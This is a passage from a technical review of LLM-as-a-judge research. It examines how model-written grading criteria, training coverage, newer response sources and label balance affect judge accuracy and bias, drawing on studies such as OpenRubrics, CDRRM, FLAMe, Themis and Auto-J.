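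How a judge applies the criteria can matter as much as their content. When Jia and colleagues re-ran Auto-Rubric with Qwen3-235B, it scored 74.3% on JudgeBench, while the Auto-Rubric paper reports 86.3% with criteria from the same dataset. Jia and colleagues graded each response separately, which probably explains much of the gap.

### Training a model to write the criteria

Another approach is to train a criteria writer, a model that produces criteria for each new request. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset for this purpose. A language model sees the preferred and rejected responses and writes criteria in the form of hard rules, which restate explicit requirements, and principles, which describe general qualities such as sound reasoning. The researchers keep the criteria only if the model reproduces the original preference label when it judges with them.

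They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to write criteria from the request alone and another to judge with them. An untrained Qwen3-8B doing both jobs averaged 57.7% over ten tests, while the trained pair averaged 70.1%. About half of this gain came from two categories of RewardBench 2. The comparison does not separate the effects of better criteria and a better judge.

One test request asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other trained judges chose a response that broke this limit. The criteria writer made the limit a hard rule, and the judge using its criteria chose the response that followed it. Because the writer is not given the responses, it cannot tailor its criteria to either one, and the same criteria can be used to judge any number of responses to that request.

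Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, trained a model to write criteria and tested it with an untrained judge and with one they had fine-tuned on 3,000 items. To make this model's training data, a teacher model examines each response separately and quotes evidence for its strengths and faults. It then turns the differences between the responses into a short list of criteria. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, with an untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge.

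| Criteria | Training items for the writer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 76.4% |
| Trained writer, without the separate examination of each response | 3,000 | 79.0% |
| CDRRM | 1,000 | 85.6% |
| CDRRM | 3,000 | 85.8% |
| CDRRM | 12,000 | 86.0% |

With CDRRM's criteria writer trained on 3,000 items, fine-tuning the judge as well raised the average from 85.8% to 87.0%. Increasing the writer's training data from 1,000 to 12,000 items added only 0.4 points, a much flatter curve than JudgeLM's. But the writer is given both responses before it writes the criteria. In one example, a user wants an executive summary of a company's website, and one of the two responses breaks off mid-sentence. The writer's first criterion is that the summary must not be cut off, which nearly settles the verdict before the judge applies it. Much of the untrained judge's performance may therefore come from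 the trained writer, which is in effect already judging the responses.

Criteria work better when the model writes them after seeing the responses. Open Rubric System's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 90.7% to 86.2% when it wrote them from the request alone.

CDRRM also starts from a low baseline. Without criteria, its Qwen3-8B judge scored 74.7% on RM-Bench, 12 points lower than the same model in the Auto-Rubric experiments, which let it reason at length before answering. CDRRM's prompt for judging with criteria turns that reasoning off, and with this prompt the judge scored 86.1%, about the same as the model scored with reasoning but no criteria. The criteria may have supplied analysis that the judge could have done itself.

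A small training set can still depend on many labels. CDRRM's training items come from OpenRubrics, where two reward models, including the Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B, chose the better and worse responses to the science and medical requests.

### Turning pairwise labels into grades

J1 showed that pairwise labels can also train a judge to grade single responses. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) uses such labels to train a judge that bases its grades on criteria.

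If the judge only marks each criterion as met or unmet, many responses tie. Rubric-ARROW uses the judge's probabilities instead and scores each criterion as

d = p(true) − p(false)

Suppose the judge gives one response a 95% probability of meeting a criterion and another response 60%. Their scores on that criterion are 0.9 and 0.2, whereas a simple count of criteria met would give both 1. Each response's grade is the weighted average of its scores over all criteria.

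Training then alternates between the judge and the criteria writer. In its phase, the judge grades each response several times. Each grade for the labelled winner earns a reward of 1 if it is above the other response's average grade, and each grade for the other response earns 1 if it is below the winner's average.

| Response | Grades | Average | Grades that earn a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled winner | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
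| Other response | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 |

Six of the eight grades earn a reward, and GRPO makes the reasoning behind them more likely. Comparing each grade with an average makes the reward less dependent on luck. If grades vary normally with standard deviation σ, and the winner's true grade is higher by Δ, the chance of a correct reward is

Φ( Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)) )

where n is the number of grades per response and Φ is the normal distribution function. With Δ = σ, the chance is 76% for one grade per response and 81% for four.

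In the writer's phase, the judge stays fixed. The writer produces several sets of criteria for a request and receives a reward for each set if the judge, using that set, grades the labelled winner above the other response. Long or repetitive lists incur a penalty.

An untrained Qwen3-8B that graded responses against its own criteria averaged 57.3% on the same ten tests used in OpenRubrics. Brief SFT on OpenRubrics criteria and GPT-5-mini's judgments raised the average to 69.3%, and reinforcement learning, the new part of the method, raised it to 73.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from SFT. The final system still did better than the OpenRubrics pairwise judge, which averaged 70.1%.

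Using probabilities to break ties had mixed results. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, the probabilities picked out the right response in 98 of 140 tied comparisons, against 63 for random numbers. On IFBench, a similar test, they did so in 68 of 115, against 67 for random numbers.

### Can small models apply criteria?

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) tested how strong a model has to be to apply written criteria. The study gave Qwen3 models one response and one criterion at a time and asked whether the response met the criterion. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels. The table gives weighted accuracy for general requests and macro-F1 for science questions. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The probes use each model's activations without changing the model.

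| Model size | General, written verdict | General, probe | Science, written verdict | Science, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.790 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.864 |

Without training, the two smallest models could barely apply criteria, and even the 8B model did poorly on science. Some of their errors were answers in the wrong format. The probes show that the models contained much of the necessary information but could not reliably use it to reach a verdict.

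A little training fixed most of this. With labels for 100 science questions, or roughly 1,500 single-criterion decisions, the 1.7B model's probe reached 0.805. Builders who must use a small judge may therefore gain more from labels that teach it to apply criteria than from better criteria. However, the probes learned to match GPT-4o, and in the researchers' check, people disagreed with GPT-4o mainly on softer criteria such as completeness and clarity.

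Larger models also have trouble with some criteria. Open Rubric System's Qwen3-8B judge was right on 92.9% of the mathematics items in RewardBench 2 but only 26.9% of those that test precise instructions. Small models have difficulty counting words or checking that a response avoids a certain letter, even though such criteria are easy to write.

### Do preferences reduce to a few criteria?

*Auto-Rubric* concludes that a small set of criteria governs human preferences. Some of its evidence is good. Five runs on different samples of comparisons gave almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points for Qwen3-32B on RewardBench 2. *CDRRM* likewise reports that removing a few criteria from each item in an existing dataset changed a trained judge's accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

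But 70 labels carry at most 70 bits of information, so nearly everything in the criteria must have come from Qwen3-32B's earlier training and the texts it compared. The result is stronger evidence that a few labels can bring out a model's existing standards than that human preferences are simple.

The five headings also leave the difficult decisions to the judge. One calls for concise wording and another for sufficient depth, but neither covers what to do when the two conflict. When a single heading favored one response in a held-out comparison, that choice matched the label only 59% to 68% of the time, depending on the heading. Much of the preference must therefore depend on how the judge interprets and balances the headings.

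A second dataset provides some reassurance about the choice of annotators. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.4% with criteria from UltraFeedback, almost the same as with criteria from HelpSteer3. Four of the five headings are similar, but the fifth covers ethics in UltraFeedback and tone and character in HelpSteer3. However, GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so this compares one group of people with a model rather than groups of people with different tastes. Both sets of criteria were also tested on the same four benchmarks, which mostly reward accuracy and following instructions, so criteria that differed on humor or formality could score equally well.

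Even on these benchmarks, criteria help more with some kinds of judgment than others. They raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 8.8 points for factuality but only 0.6 for mathematics, where the judge already treated correctness as the criterion. On the hardest chat comparisons in RM-Bench, they raised its accuracy from 37% to 51%, which is still no better than guessing.

The Chinese preferences in Open Rubric System's test cover more than 40 kinds of request and come closest to a test of taste. A general guideline was not enough for them, so Jia and colleagues studied the judge's errors on a small set of similar comparisons and added principles for that domain, with people reviewing the changes. This raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%.

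## Does wider coverage help on tasks the judge has never seen?

Wider coverage helps on many unseen tasks, mainly those that resemble something in the judge's training data. It helps much less when the judge has to answer in an unfamiliar format. A task can be new to a judge in four ways:

- The scenario is new, as when a judge trained on emails and essays has to compare calls to software tools.
- The evaluation format is new, as when a judge trained on comparisons has to grade single responses.
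- The question is new, although the judge has trained on others of the same kind.
- The responses come from newer models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

Most benchmarks combine several of these, so a low score doesn't reveal which one caused the difficulty.

### Training on one scenario at a time

When Li and colleagues left scenarios out of Auto-J's training, its accuracy on them fell by one to three points, which is within sampling error. Hu and colleagues ran a more extreme test with Themis. They trained ten judges, each on 800 items from a single scenario, and tested each judge on all ten scenarios.

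All ten judges did better overall than the untrained model, so even very narrow training helped. The effects on individual scenarios were uneven:

- Data from informative and professional writing raised scores in every scenario.
- Data from closed questions lowered scores in several scenarios, including open questions and translation.
- Data from translation lowered scores on translation, and data from programming lowered scores on programming.

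The last result is surprising, since one would expect a judge to do best on the kind of request it trained on. Hu and colleagues attribute it to flaws in the GPT-4 evaluations the judges learned from. If GPT-4 judges translations badly, training on 800 of its translation evaluations could make a judge worse at that task. Chance may also have contributed, because one of the two test sets has only 50 graded translations and no programming items, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

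Hu and colleagues also grouped nine of the scenarios by the effect their data had on the judges. Someone building a judge could not have predicted the grouping from the scenarios' names. Mathematics and programming ended up together, as one might guess, but translation joined role-play, rewriting and professional writing, and creative writing joined open questions and reading comprehension.

This experiment separates the effect of scenario choice from that of data quantity, because every judge had 800 items. It doesn't test breadth, because each judge trained on only one scenario.

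### FLAMe: 102 training tasks

Vu and colleagues tested wider task coverage on a much larger scale. They trained FLAMe on 102 tasks and evaluated it on 53 others, grouped into 12 benchmarks. They report that FLAMe beat prompted judges from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 8 of the 12.

That count takes the best of three versions of FLAMe on each benchmark. It also includes HelpSteer, whose training data FLAMe had used. The main version alone led on five benchmarks, four of them held out. The table shows its scores on all 11 held-out benchmarks, next to those of PaLM-2-24B, the model it started from.

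| Held-out benchmark | PaLM-2-24B | FLAMe | Best prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 62.9 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Claims checked against a document | 54.8 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| Grades for summaries | 13.3 | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| Continuations of a text (ContrSearch) | 46.0 | 69.9 | 57.5 |
| Continuations of a text (RankGen) | 58.2 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 52.3 | 58.2 | 55.5 |
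| Helpful, honest and harmless answers | 85.5 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| Literary translation | 62.5 | 67.2 | 72.7 |
| Long answers to questions | 70.3 | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| Paraphrases | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.6 |
| Poems | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.9 |

The comparison with PaLM-2-24B is more informative than the one with GPT-4o, because it involves only one base model. Training raised the score on nine of the eleven benchmarks. The median gain was 5.9 points, but the gain exceeded 20 points on four benchmarks.

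Three of those four closely resembled tasks in the training data. FLAMe had trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs and mathematics solutions, which also appear in RewardBench. It had also trained on about a dozen datasets for judging whether a text is factually supported. For the summaries, it had trained on comparisons from the same dataset, and only the grades were new. Training on 5.3 million human judgments did not improve results on poems and paraphrases, which had no close match in the training data.

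ContrSearch is the exception, with a gain of 24 points and no obviously similar training task. However, FLAMe's ContrSearch score fell from 69.9 to 57.5 after the 50 extra training steps that improved its RewardBench score. Apart from RewardBench, Vu and colleagues used at most 256 examples per task. This gives a standard error of about 3 points on each task, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

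Vu and colleagues also found that different FLAMe versions' scores on RewardBench correlated only weakly with their scores on the other held-out tasks. Developers who use RewardBench to choose between versions of a judge may therefore choose one that does worse on other tasks.

Comparing FLAMe with PaLM-2-24B can't show how much of the improvement came from breadth. FLAMe had access to 5.3 million judgments that PaLM-2-24B did not, so the number of tasks and the amount of data changed together. A version trained on the same number of judgments from only ten tasks would have separated the two effects.

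### Tool use and code tests

FARE-8B, whose training data included pairs from the tool-use benchmark When2Call, scored 80.3% on that benchmark, up from 59.7% for the model it started from. The benchmark has 300 requests, each with one right action and three wrong ones, which makes 900 comparisons. The eight other trained judges that Xu and colleagues tested on it scored between 19.9% and 56.0%.

Qwen3-8B, a chat model of the same size that was not trained as a judge, scored 64.8%, higher than any of the eight other trained judges. Training on other kinds of comparison may have made those judges worse at this one, but we can't confirm that from these figures, because the judges started from different and mostly older models. Xu and colleagues also don't list the other judges' training data, so some of those judges may have been trained on a little tool use.

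Comparing code tests is a better example of transfer to a new task. Xu and colleagues had FARE-20B compare test cases, the small programs that check whether other code works. FARE's code data appear to cover programs and repairs rather than test cases, yet broad training raised its consistent accuracy 11.7 points above that of its base model. Training on a small amount of closely related data, 15,000 more code comparisons, added another 10.5 points.

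### New evaluation formats

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four trained judges on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only on comparisons, Prometheus only on single-response grading, and Auto-J on both. The first three columns show accuracy on comparisons, with ties allowed. Auto-J's test also requires the same verdict when the two responses are swapped. The last column shows the correlation with GPT-4's grades on Prometheus's test.

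| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B, comparing | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – |
| Prometheus 13B, grading each response | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
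| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Prometheus failed at comparing two responses directly. Its scores on the first two tests were below the 33% expected by chance, which suggests that many of its outputs contained no usable verdict.

When Huang and colleagues had Prometheus grade each response separately and then compared the grades, its score on Auto-J's test rose from 16.2% to 47.8%, above JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5. Separate grading has an advantage on that test because the order of the responses can't affect it. Still, Prometheus had evidently learned something general about quality that showed only in its grades.

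Judges trained on comparisons, by contrast, did poorly at grading single responses. JudgeLM's and PandaLM's grades correlated at only about 0.4 with GPT-4's. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, reached 0.61, close to GPT-3.5's correlation. Its 960 graded responses may have been enough to teach it the format, although its larger size may also have helped.

Even a different prompt for a familiar format can make a trained judge fail to grade some or all items. Auto-J produced no valid grades when Hu and colleagues gave it the prompt they had written for Themis. Another trained judge, CritiqueLLM, completed only about 70% of the items.

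Huang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to test the four judges, all trained on single-turn requests, on multi-turn conversations. The judges scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, and GPT-4 scored 66.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost their ability to generalize. But they report no scores for the models before they were trained as judges, so the models may never have had this ability.

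### Transfer between datasets

The judges transferred fairly well within the comparison format. JudgeLM beat GPT-3.5 on both PandaLM's and Auto-J's tests. Auto-J beat GPT-3.5 on all three comparison tests, and it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, 72.2% to 69.0%.

Auto-J had nearly twice as many parameters as PandaLM and started from a newer model, so its lead may not come from its 58 scenarios. Huang and colleagues trained a new judge on PandaLM's data, starting from Vicuna-7B, a chat model that is also newer than PandaLM's base model. This judge scored 72.4%, practically the same as Auto-J, so PandaLM's low score was due at least partly to its base model. But Auto-J did as well on this test as a judge trained on data made for it, although Auto-J had trained on different requests and far fewer items.

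### Are trained judges just classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier". By this they mean a model that has fitted the patterns in one dataset and has lost the general ability to follow instructions. Their main evidence comes from training three kinds of model on each judge's data:

- Vicuna-7B, which writes its verdict as text;
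- the same model with a new output layer that picks a label or predicts a grade;
- DeBERTa, a language model about 20 times smaller, with the same kind of output layer.

| Model | JudgeLM's data | PandaLM's data | Auto-J's data | Prometheus's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, picking a label | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.85 |
| DeBERTa, picking a label | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.84 |

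On three of the four datasets, the small classifier was about as accurate as the large model. The three models also made similar choices. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 score between any two of them was at least 82.7, compared with about 65 between each of them and GPT-4.

These results show that a small model can learn most of what three of these test sets measure, but the large model may still have learned more. Checking this would require testing all three models on unfamiliar data, and Huang and colleagues don't report how each model did on the others' tests. The models' agreement is also weak evidence, because any three models that learned the same labels well would agree with each other.

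Auto-J's data are the exception, with DeBERTa scoring 31.7% and Vicuna 47.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the test items were longer than the 512 tokens DeBERTa can read. Alternatively, the 58 scenarios may be too varied for a small classifier to learn from a few thousand comparisons. If so, the classifier argument would apply mainly to narrow datasets, but nobody has tested this explanation against the first.

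The second part of the argument is that trained judges ignore new instructions. When Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J to look only for factual errors, its accuracy on three kinds of text was 58.3%, 53.1% and 63.1%. This was no better than the 59.6%, 53.5% and 64.5% it scored with its ordinary prompt, which doesn't mention factual errors. JudgeLM and PandaLM likewise kept to their usual output format when prompted to explain first and give the verdict afterwards.

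Other results from the same experiments fit the argument less well. When Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J to compare responses for safety, the adapted prompt raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so the judge had not lost all ability to follow instructions. They also criticize trained judges because adding examples to the prompt didn't help. On PandaLM's test, examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy from 68.2% to 41.1%, but they also lowered GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%.

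The judges in this study date from 2023, and each was trained with one or two fixed prompts. Later judges were trained on more varied data. Hu and colleagues varied the criteria and rating scales in Themis's prompts, and Xu and colleagues mixed several formats for FARE. Some classifier-like behavior may still remain. On When2Call, FARE-20B scored 76.7% with a critique and 89.1% without one, which suggests that it had learned to recognize the right kind of action directly and that writing out its reasons interfered.

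### Responses from newer models

A judge's training data age as new models appear. To measure the effect, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, treat the judge's input as draws from two distributions, one of questions and one of responses:

X = Q × R × R

Q is the distribution of questions, and R is the distribution that the two responses in each comparison come from. Either can change without the other. For example, a new exam changes Q, and a new chat model changes R.

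Singh and colleagues collected responses from nine open chat models released between June 2024 and March 2025. On DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems, the weak models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the strong ones solved 42% to 50%. Each comparison pairs a right and a wrong response from the same model.

They then trained some judges on weak responses and others on strong ones. Each comparison used the same questions, base model and amount of data, about 70,000 items for mathematics. GPT-4o wrote the critiques. The table shows, for example, the consistent accuracy of judges based on Mistral-24B and trained with SFT and DPO together. The test questions were not in the training data.

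| Judge | Weak responses | Strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on weak responses | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on strong responses | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Four measures are used to compare these numbers. In their definitions, A is accuracy, with a subscript for the responses being tested, and J is a judge, with a subscript for the responses it was trained on. The ranges cover every combination of base model and training method that Singh and colleagues tried. MMLU-Pro, their second dataset, has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

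| Measure | Definition | Example | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | A_strong(J_weak) − A_weak(J_weak) | −6.2 | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | A_strong(J_strong) − A_strong(J_weak) | +5.9 | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | A_weak(J_strong) − A_weak(J_weak) | −2.9 | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| CompatibilityShift | A_weak(J_strong) − A_strong(J_strong) | −2.6 | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

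FutureProof is negative in every case, so judges trained on weak responses were always less accurate on strong ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges don't generalize to newer models, but almost all of the loss can be explained by strong responses being harder to judge. In mathematics, untrained models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on strong responses, or 3.5 on average, and the trained judges lost 3.6 on average. On MMLU-Pro, the average loss was 1.4 points for the untrained models and 0.9 for the trained judges. What the judges had learned from weak responses was therefore about as useful on strong ones.

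RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that training data go out of date, because it compares two judges on the same test. Training on strong responses was better in every case, by an average of 4.1 points in mathematics and 2.7 on MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, the gain did not clearly depend on the judge's size. With DPO alone, the gain was 7.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.3 for Ministral-8B and 4.4 for Mistral-24B.

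Strong responses might be better training material for any test. Subtracting BackCompatibility from RefreshAdvantage removes this effect and any difference in difficulty between the tests. The remaining benefit, which comes from matching the training responses to the test responses, averages 5.2 points in mathematics and 1.9 on MMLU-Pro.

The results may differ between the two datasets because the mistakes are of different kinds. Stronger models may make subtler errors in long mathematical solutions, while many MMLU-Pro questions depend on knowledge that a judge either has or lacks. The gap between today's models and those of early 2025 is also much wider than the gap between this study's two groups, so a judge trained on old responses could now be further behind.

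### Updating an old judge

Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Singh and colleagues also tried updating judges already trained on weak responses with one more pass of DPO on strong responses. They concluded that this removed most of the advantage of retraining, but the accuracy figures in their paper do not support this.

| Base model | Trained on weak responses | Then updated | Trained on strong responses |
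|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The table gives accuracy on strong responses in mathematics. The update helped Llama but did almost nothing for the other two models, and training from scratch on strong responses was still about four points better for all three. The paper's chart is meant to show this remaining advantage, but it seems to plot how much the update improved the old judge. Its values are close to zero for two of the models because the update barely helped them.

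The gap between weak and strong responses shrank, as Singh and colleagues say, but for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B this was mainly because the updated judges had become worse on weak responses. A longer update or a mixture of old and new data might do better, but Singh and colleagues did not test either.

### New questions of a familiar kind

Singh and colleagues also measured how each judge's accuracy changes on new questions. They tested each judge on new responses to questions from its training data, then on responses from the same models to questions that were not in that data. QuestionGen is the second accuracy minus the first.

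In mathematics, it ranged from −10.2 to +0.6 points, with an average of −4.9, and on MMLU-Pro from −4.5 to −1.1. Question difficulty explains little of the loss here. In mathematics, the untrained models scored only 0.3 points lower on the unseen questions than on the others, so most of the loss came from training.

The likely cause is that the judges had memorized answers. DeepScaleR has about 40,000 problems, so the 70,000 training items must include many repeated questions. Each judge went through the data three times, and every item reveals which of two answers is right. A judge that remembers the answer to a problem can grade a new solution by checking only its last line. Mistral-24B, the largest of the three models, had the biggest losses, possibly because it memorized more.

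Most of what the judges learned carried over to unfamiliar questions. Training Mistral-24B on strong responses with SFT and DPO raised its accuracy on such responses by 43.6 points for familiar questions and 33.1 points for unfamiliar ones, about three quarters as much.

Builders should therefore keep all comparisons about the same question together when they divide their data into training and test sets. If they divide the comparisons at random, some questions will appear in both sets and the test will overstate the judge's accuracy on new ones. The risk is greatest when many comparisons come from one question, as in parts of FARE's data. But someone who uses a judge only to score models on a fixed set of questions can benefit from training it on those questions.

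### Which experiments isolate coverage?

Few of these experiments can show that coverage itself helps, because that requires changing the range of the training data while keeping the base model and the amount of data the same.

| Experiment | What changes | Same base model? | Same amount of data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J with scenarios left out | Number of scenarios | Yes | No, slightly less |
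| Themis trained on one scenario | Which scenario | Yes | Yes |
| FLAMe and PaLM-2-24B | 102 tasks or none | Yes | No |
| FARE and its base models | Many tasks or none | Yes | No |
| Cross-tests of four judges | Scenarios, formats and labels | No | No |
| Weak and strong responses | Source of the responses | Yes | Yes |

The experiments by Singh and colleagues isolate the source of the responses, and the Themis experiment isolates the choice of scenario. Neither varies the number of scenarios. The Auto-J experiment does, but it only compares 58 scenarios with 50 or 47, and the retrained judges were also trained on fewer comparisons.

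A direct test would train the same model on 3,000 comparisons three times, spread over 5, 20 or 60 scenarios, and then use scenarios missing from all three sets. It would need a fairly large test set. Suppose two of the judges differ in accuracy by δ, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

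n ≈ 7.84·d / δ²

comparisons. With d = 20% and a difference of three points, that is about 1,740, or nine times as many as the 192 in Auto-J's first test of omitted scenarios.

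## How do coverage and training data affect bias?

A judge's training data can cause biases, and adding comparisons can reduce them. The evidence is clearest for comparisons built to counter particular biases. Wider coverage may also help, but none of the studies discussed here tests it separately from other differences between judges.

A bias of form depends on a response's position in the prompt, length, polish or language, and can affect verdicts in every scenario. A blind spot concerns a kind of content, as when a judge rejects correct answers about countries that no longer exist. A blind spot may barely change the judge's average accuracy but still make the judge useless for that kind of request.

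The training process can introduce either problem in several ways:

| Source | How it can bias the judge | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A model trained to write fluent text may also prefer fluent text | Choosing polished wrong answers |
| Teacher model | The judge copies the teacher's preferences | Favoring long responses in GPT-4's style |
| Label balance | The judge falls back on the most common label when unsure | Giving too many responses a 4 |
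| Gap in coverage | No training comparison corrects a bad habit | Misjudging two answers in different languages |

### Attractive wrong answers

Huang and colleagues tested four early trained judges on LLMBar. In its four adversarial sets, the response that departs from the instruction is often more attractive. In Neighbor and GPTInst, that response answers a similar request instead of the one given. In GPTOut, GPT-4 wrote a deliberately poor answer, and in Manual, researchers built the pairs by hand.

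| Set | JudgeLM 7B | PandaLM 7B | Auto-J 13B | Prometheus 7B | DeBERTa classifier | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 62.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% | 62.0% | 93.5% |
| Neighbor | 23.1% | 16.5% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 64.2% |
| GPTInst | 26.1% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 42.4% | 76.6% |
| GPTOut | 46.8% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 27.7% | 55.3% | 76.6% |
| Manual | 28.3% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 75.0% |

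Auto-J was right on 21% to 47% of the adversarial pairs and GPT-4 on 64% to 77%. Random choice between two responses would be right 50% of the time, so the trained judges usually chose the better-looking wrong answer. Some of them can also declare a tie, which may have lowered their scores, but all four trained judges scored below even the 33% expected from random choice among three verdicts on at least three of the sets.

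The bias may have causes besides judge training. Park and colleagues ran LLMBar with the responses in both orders and found that GPT-3.5, which was prompted rather than trained to judge, scored only 20% to 40% on the adversarial sets. Huang and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from ordinary language-model training, which rewards models for producing fluent, wordy text. They point out that their DeBERTa classifier, a small model that does not generate text, did better than the trained judges.

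The classifier still scored below 50% on three of the four sets, so learning to write text cannot be the whole explanation. Its training labels may also have favored attractive responses.

### Did broad training make FLAMe less biased?

Vu and colleagues report much better results for FLAMe, the judge trained on 102 tasks with human labels. They tested it on CoBBLEr, a benchmark that measures six biases in judges, where lower scores mean less bias.

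| Test | What influences the verdict | Random choice | GPT-4 | FLAMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Position of the response | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Compassion | Real model names instead of aliases | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Length | Length of the response | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Egocentric | The judge's own authorship | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer one response | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
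| Attention | An irrelevant remark | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

FLAMe's lower average comes entirely from the compassion and egocentric tests. On the other four, FLAMe and GPT-4 both average 0.07. FLAMe was less sensitive to order and length. But it was more easily swayed by a claim about what most people prefer, even though Vu and colleagues write that it matched or beat GPT-4 on all six tests. The egocentric score is hard to interpret because they say elsewhere that FLAMe does not evaluate its own responses.

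These results suggest that broad, human-labelled training can produce a judge with little bias of form. They don't show that the training reduced the bias, because Vu and colleagues give no scores for PaLM-2-24B, the model FLAMe started from. Their scores for GPT-4 also come from an earlier study. A version of FLAMe trained on only 40,000 examples, with more weight on tasks that helped on RewardBench, had an average bias score of 0.15, so a low score did not require the full training run.

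FLAMe's results on CoBBLEr conflict less with the LLMBar results than they seem to, because the two benchmarks measure different abilities. CoBBLEr mostly tests whether irrelevant details influence a judge. A judge can ignore these details and still fail LLMBar because it doesn't notice that a response answers the wrong question.

FLAMe's RewardBench scores support this explanation. About half of the benchmark's difficult chat pairs come from LLMBar's Neighbor and GPTInst sets. Training raised FLAMe's overall score by 23 points, but its score on difficult chat rose only from 61.2% to 66.2%, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4. Broad training apparently improved FLAMe's ability to reject attractive wrong answers much less than its overall performance.

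FLAMe also differs from the early judges in its size, base model and labels, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of coverage. Hu and colleagues trained ten versions of Themis, varying the scenario while keeping the amount of data fixed, but they measured how well the judges evaluated responses, not how biased they were. An experiment that varied only the number of scenarios and tested the judges for bias could show whether coverage affects bias.

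### Unbalanced labels

The early version of Themis that gave too many responses a 4 out of 5 is a simple case of bias from label balance.

A judge trained to predict grades learns how common each one is as well as what it means. Suppose 56% of the training grades are 4s, as they were for Themis, and 14% are 3s, and a response has features that are twice as common among 3s as among 4s. The odds of a 3 against a 4 are then

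2 × 14/56 = 1/2

so the judge gives a 4. If both grades were equally common in training, the odds would be 2 to 1 in favor of a 3. Leaning toward 4 makes sense if the responses in use have the same mix of grades, but it causes errors when they are worse. In Themis's later test on AlignBench, people gave the responses an average grade of 2.9.

The table shows the effect of removing many of the 4s:

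| Judge | Average error in grade points | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Themis, all grades | 1.068 | 0.455 |
| Themis, fewer 4s | 0.908 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4, the teacher | 0.868 | 0.509 |

The balanced judge closed 80% of the gap to GPT-4 in average error but only 22% of the gap in agreement, which depends mostly on matching the human grade exactly. It made fewer large errors but was not much better at finding the right grade.

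Balancing also costs data. For the final version, Hu and colleagues left out 36% of the graded responses and 24% of the comparisons.

### What swapping the responses can remove

Training labels can also favor one position. If the first response wins 60% of the training comparisons, a judge can do better than chance by always choosing it. Adding a copy of each comparison with the responses swapped, as Li and colleagues did for Auto-J, removes this shortcut because each position then wins equally often.

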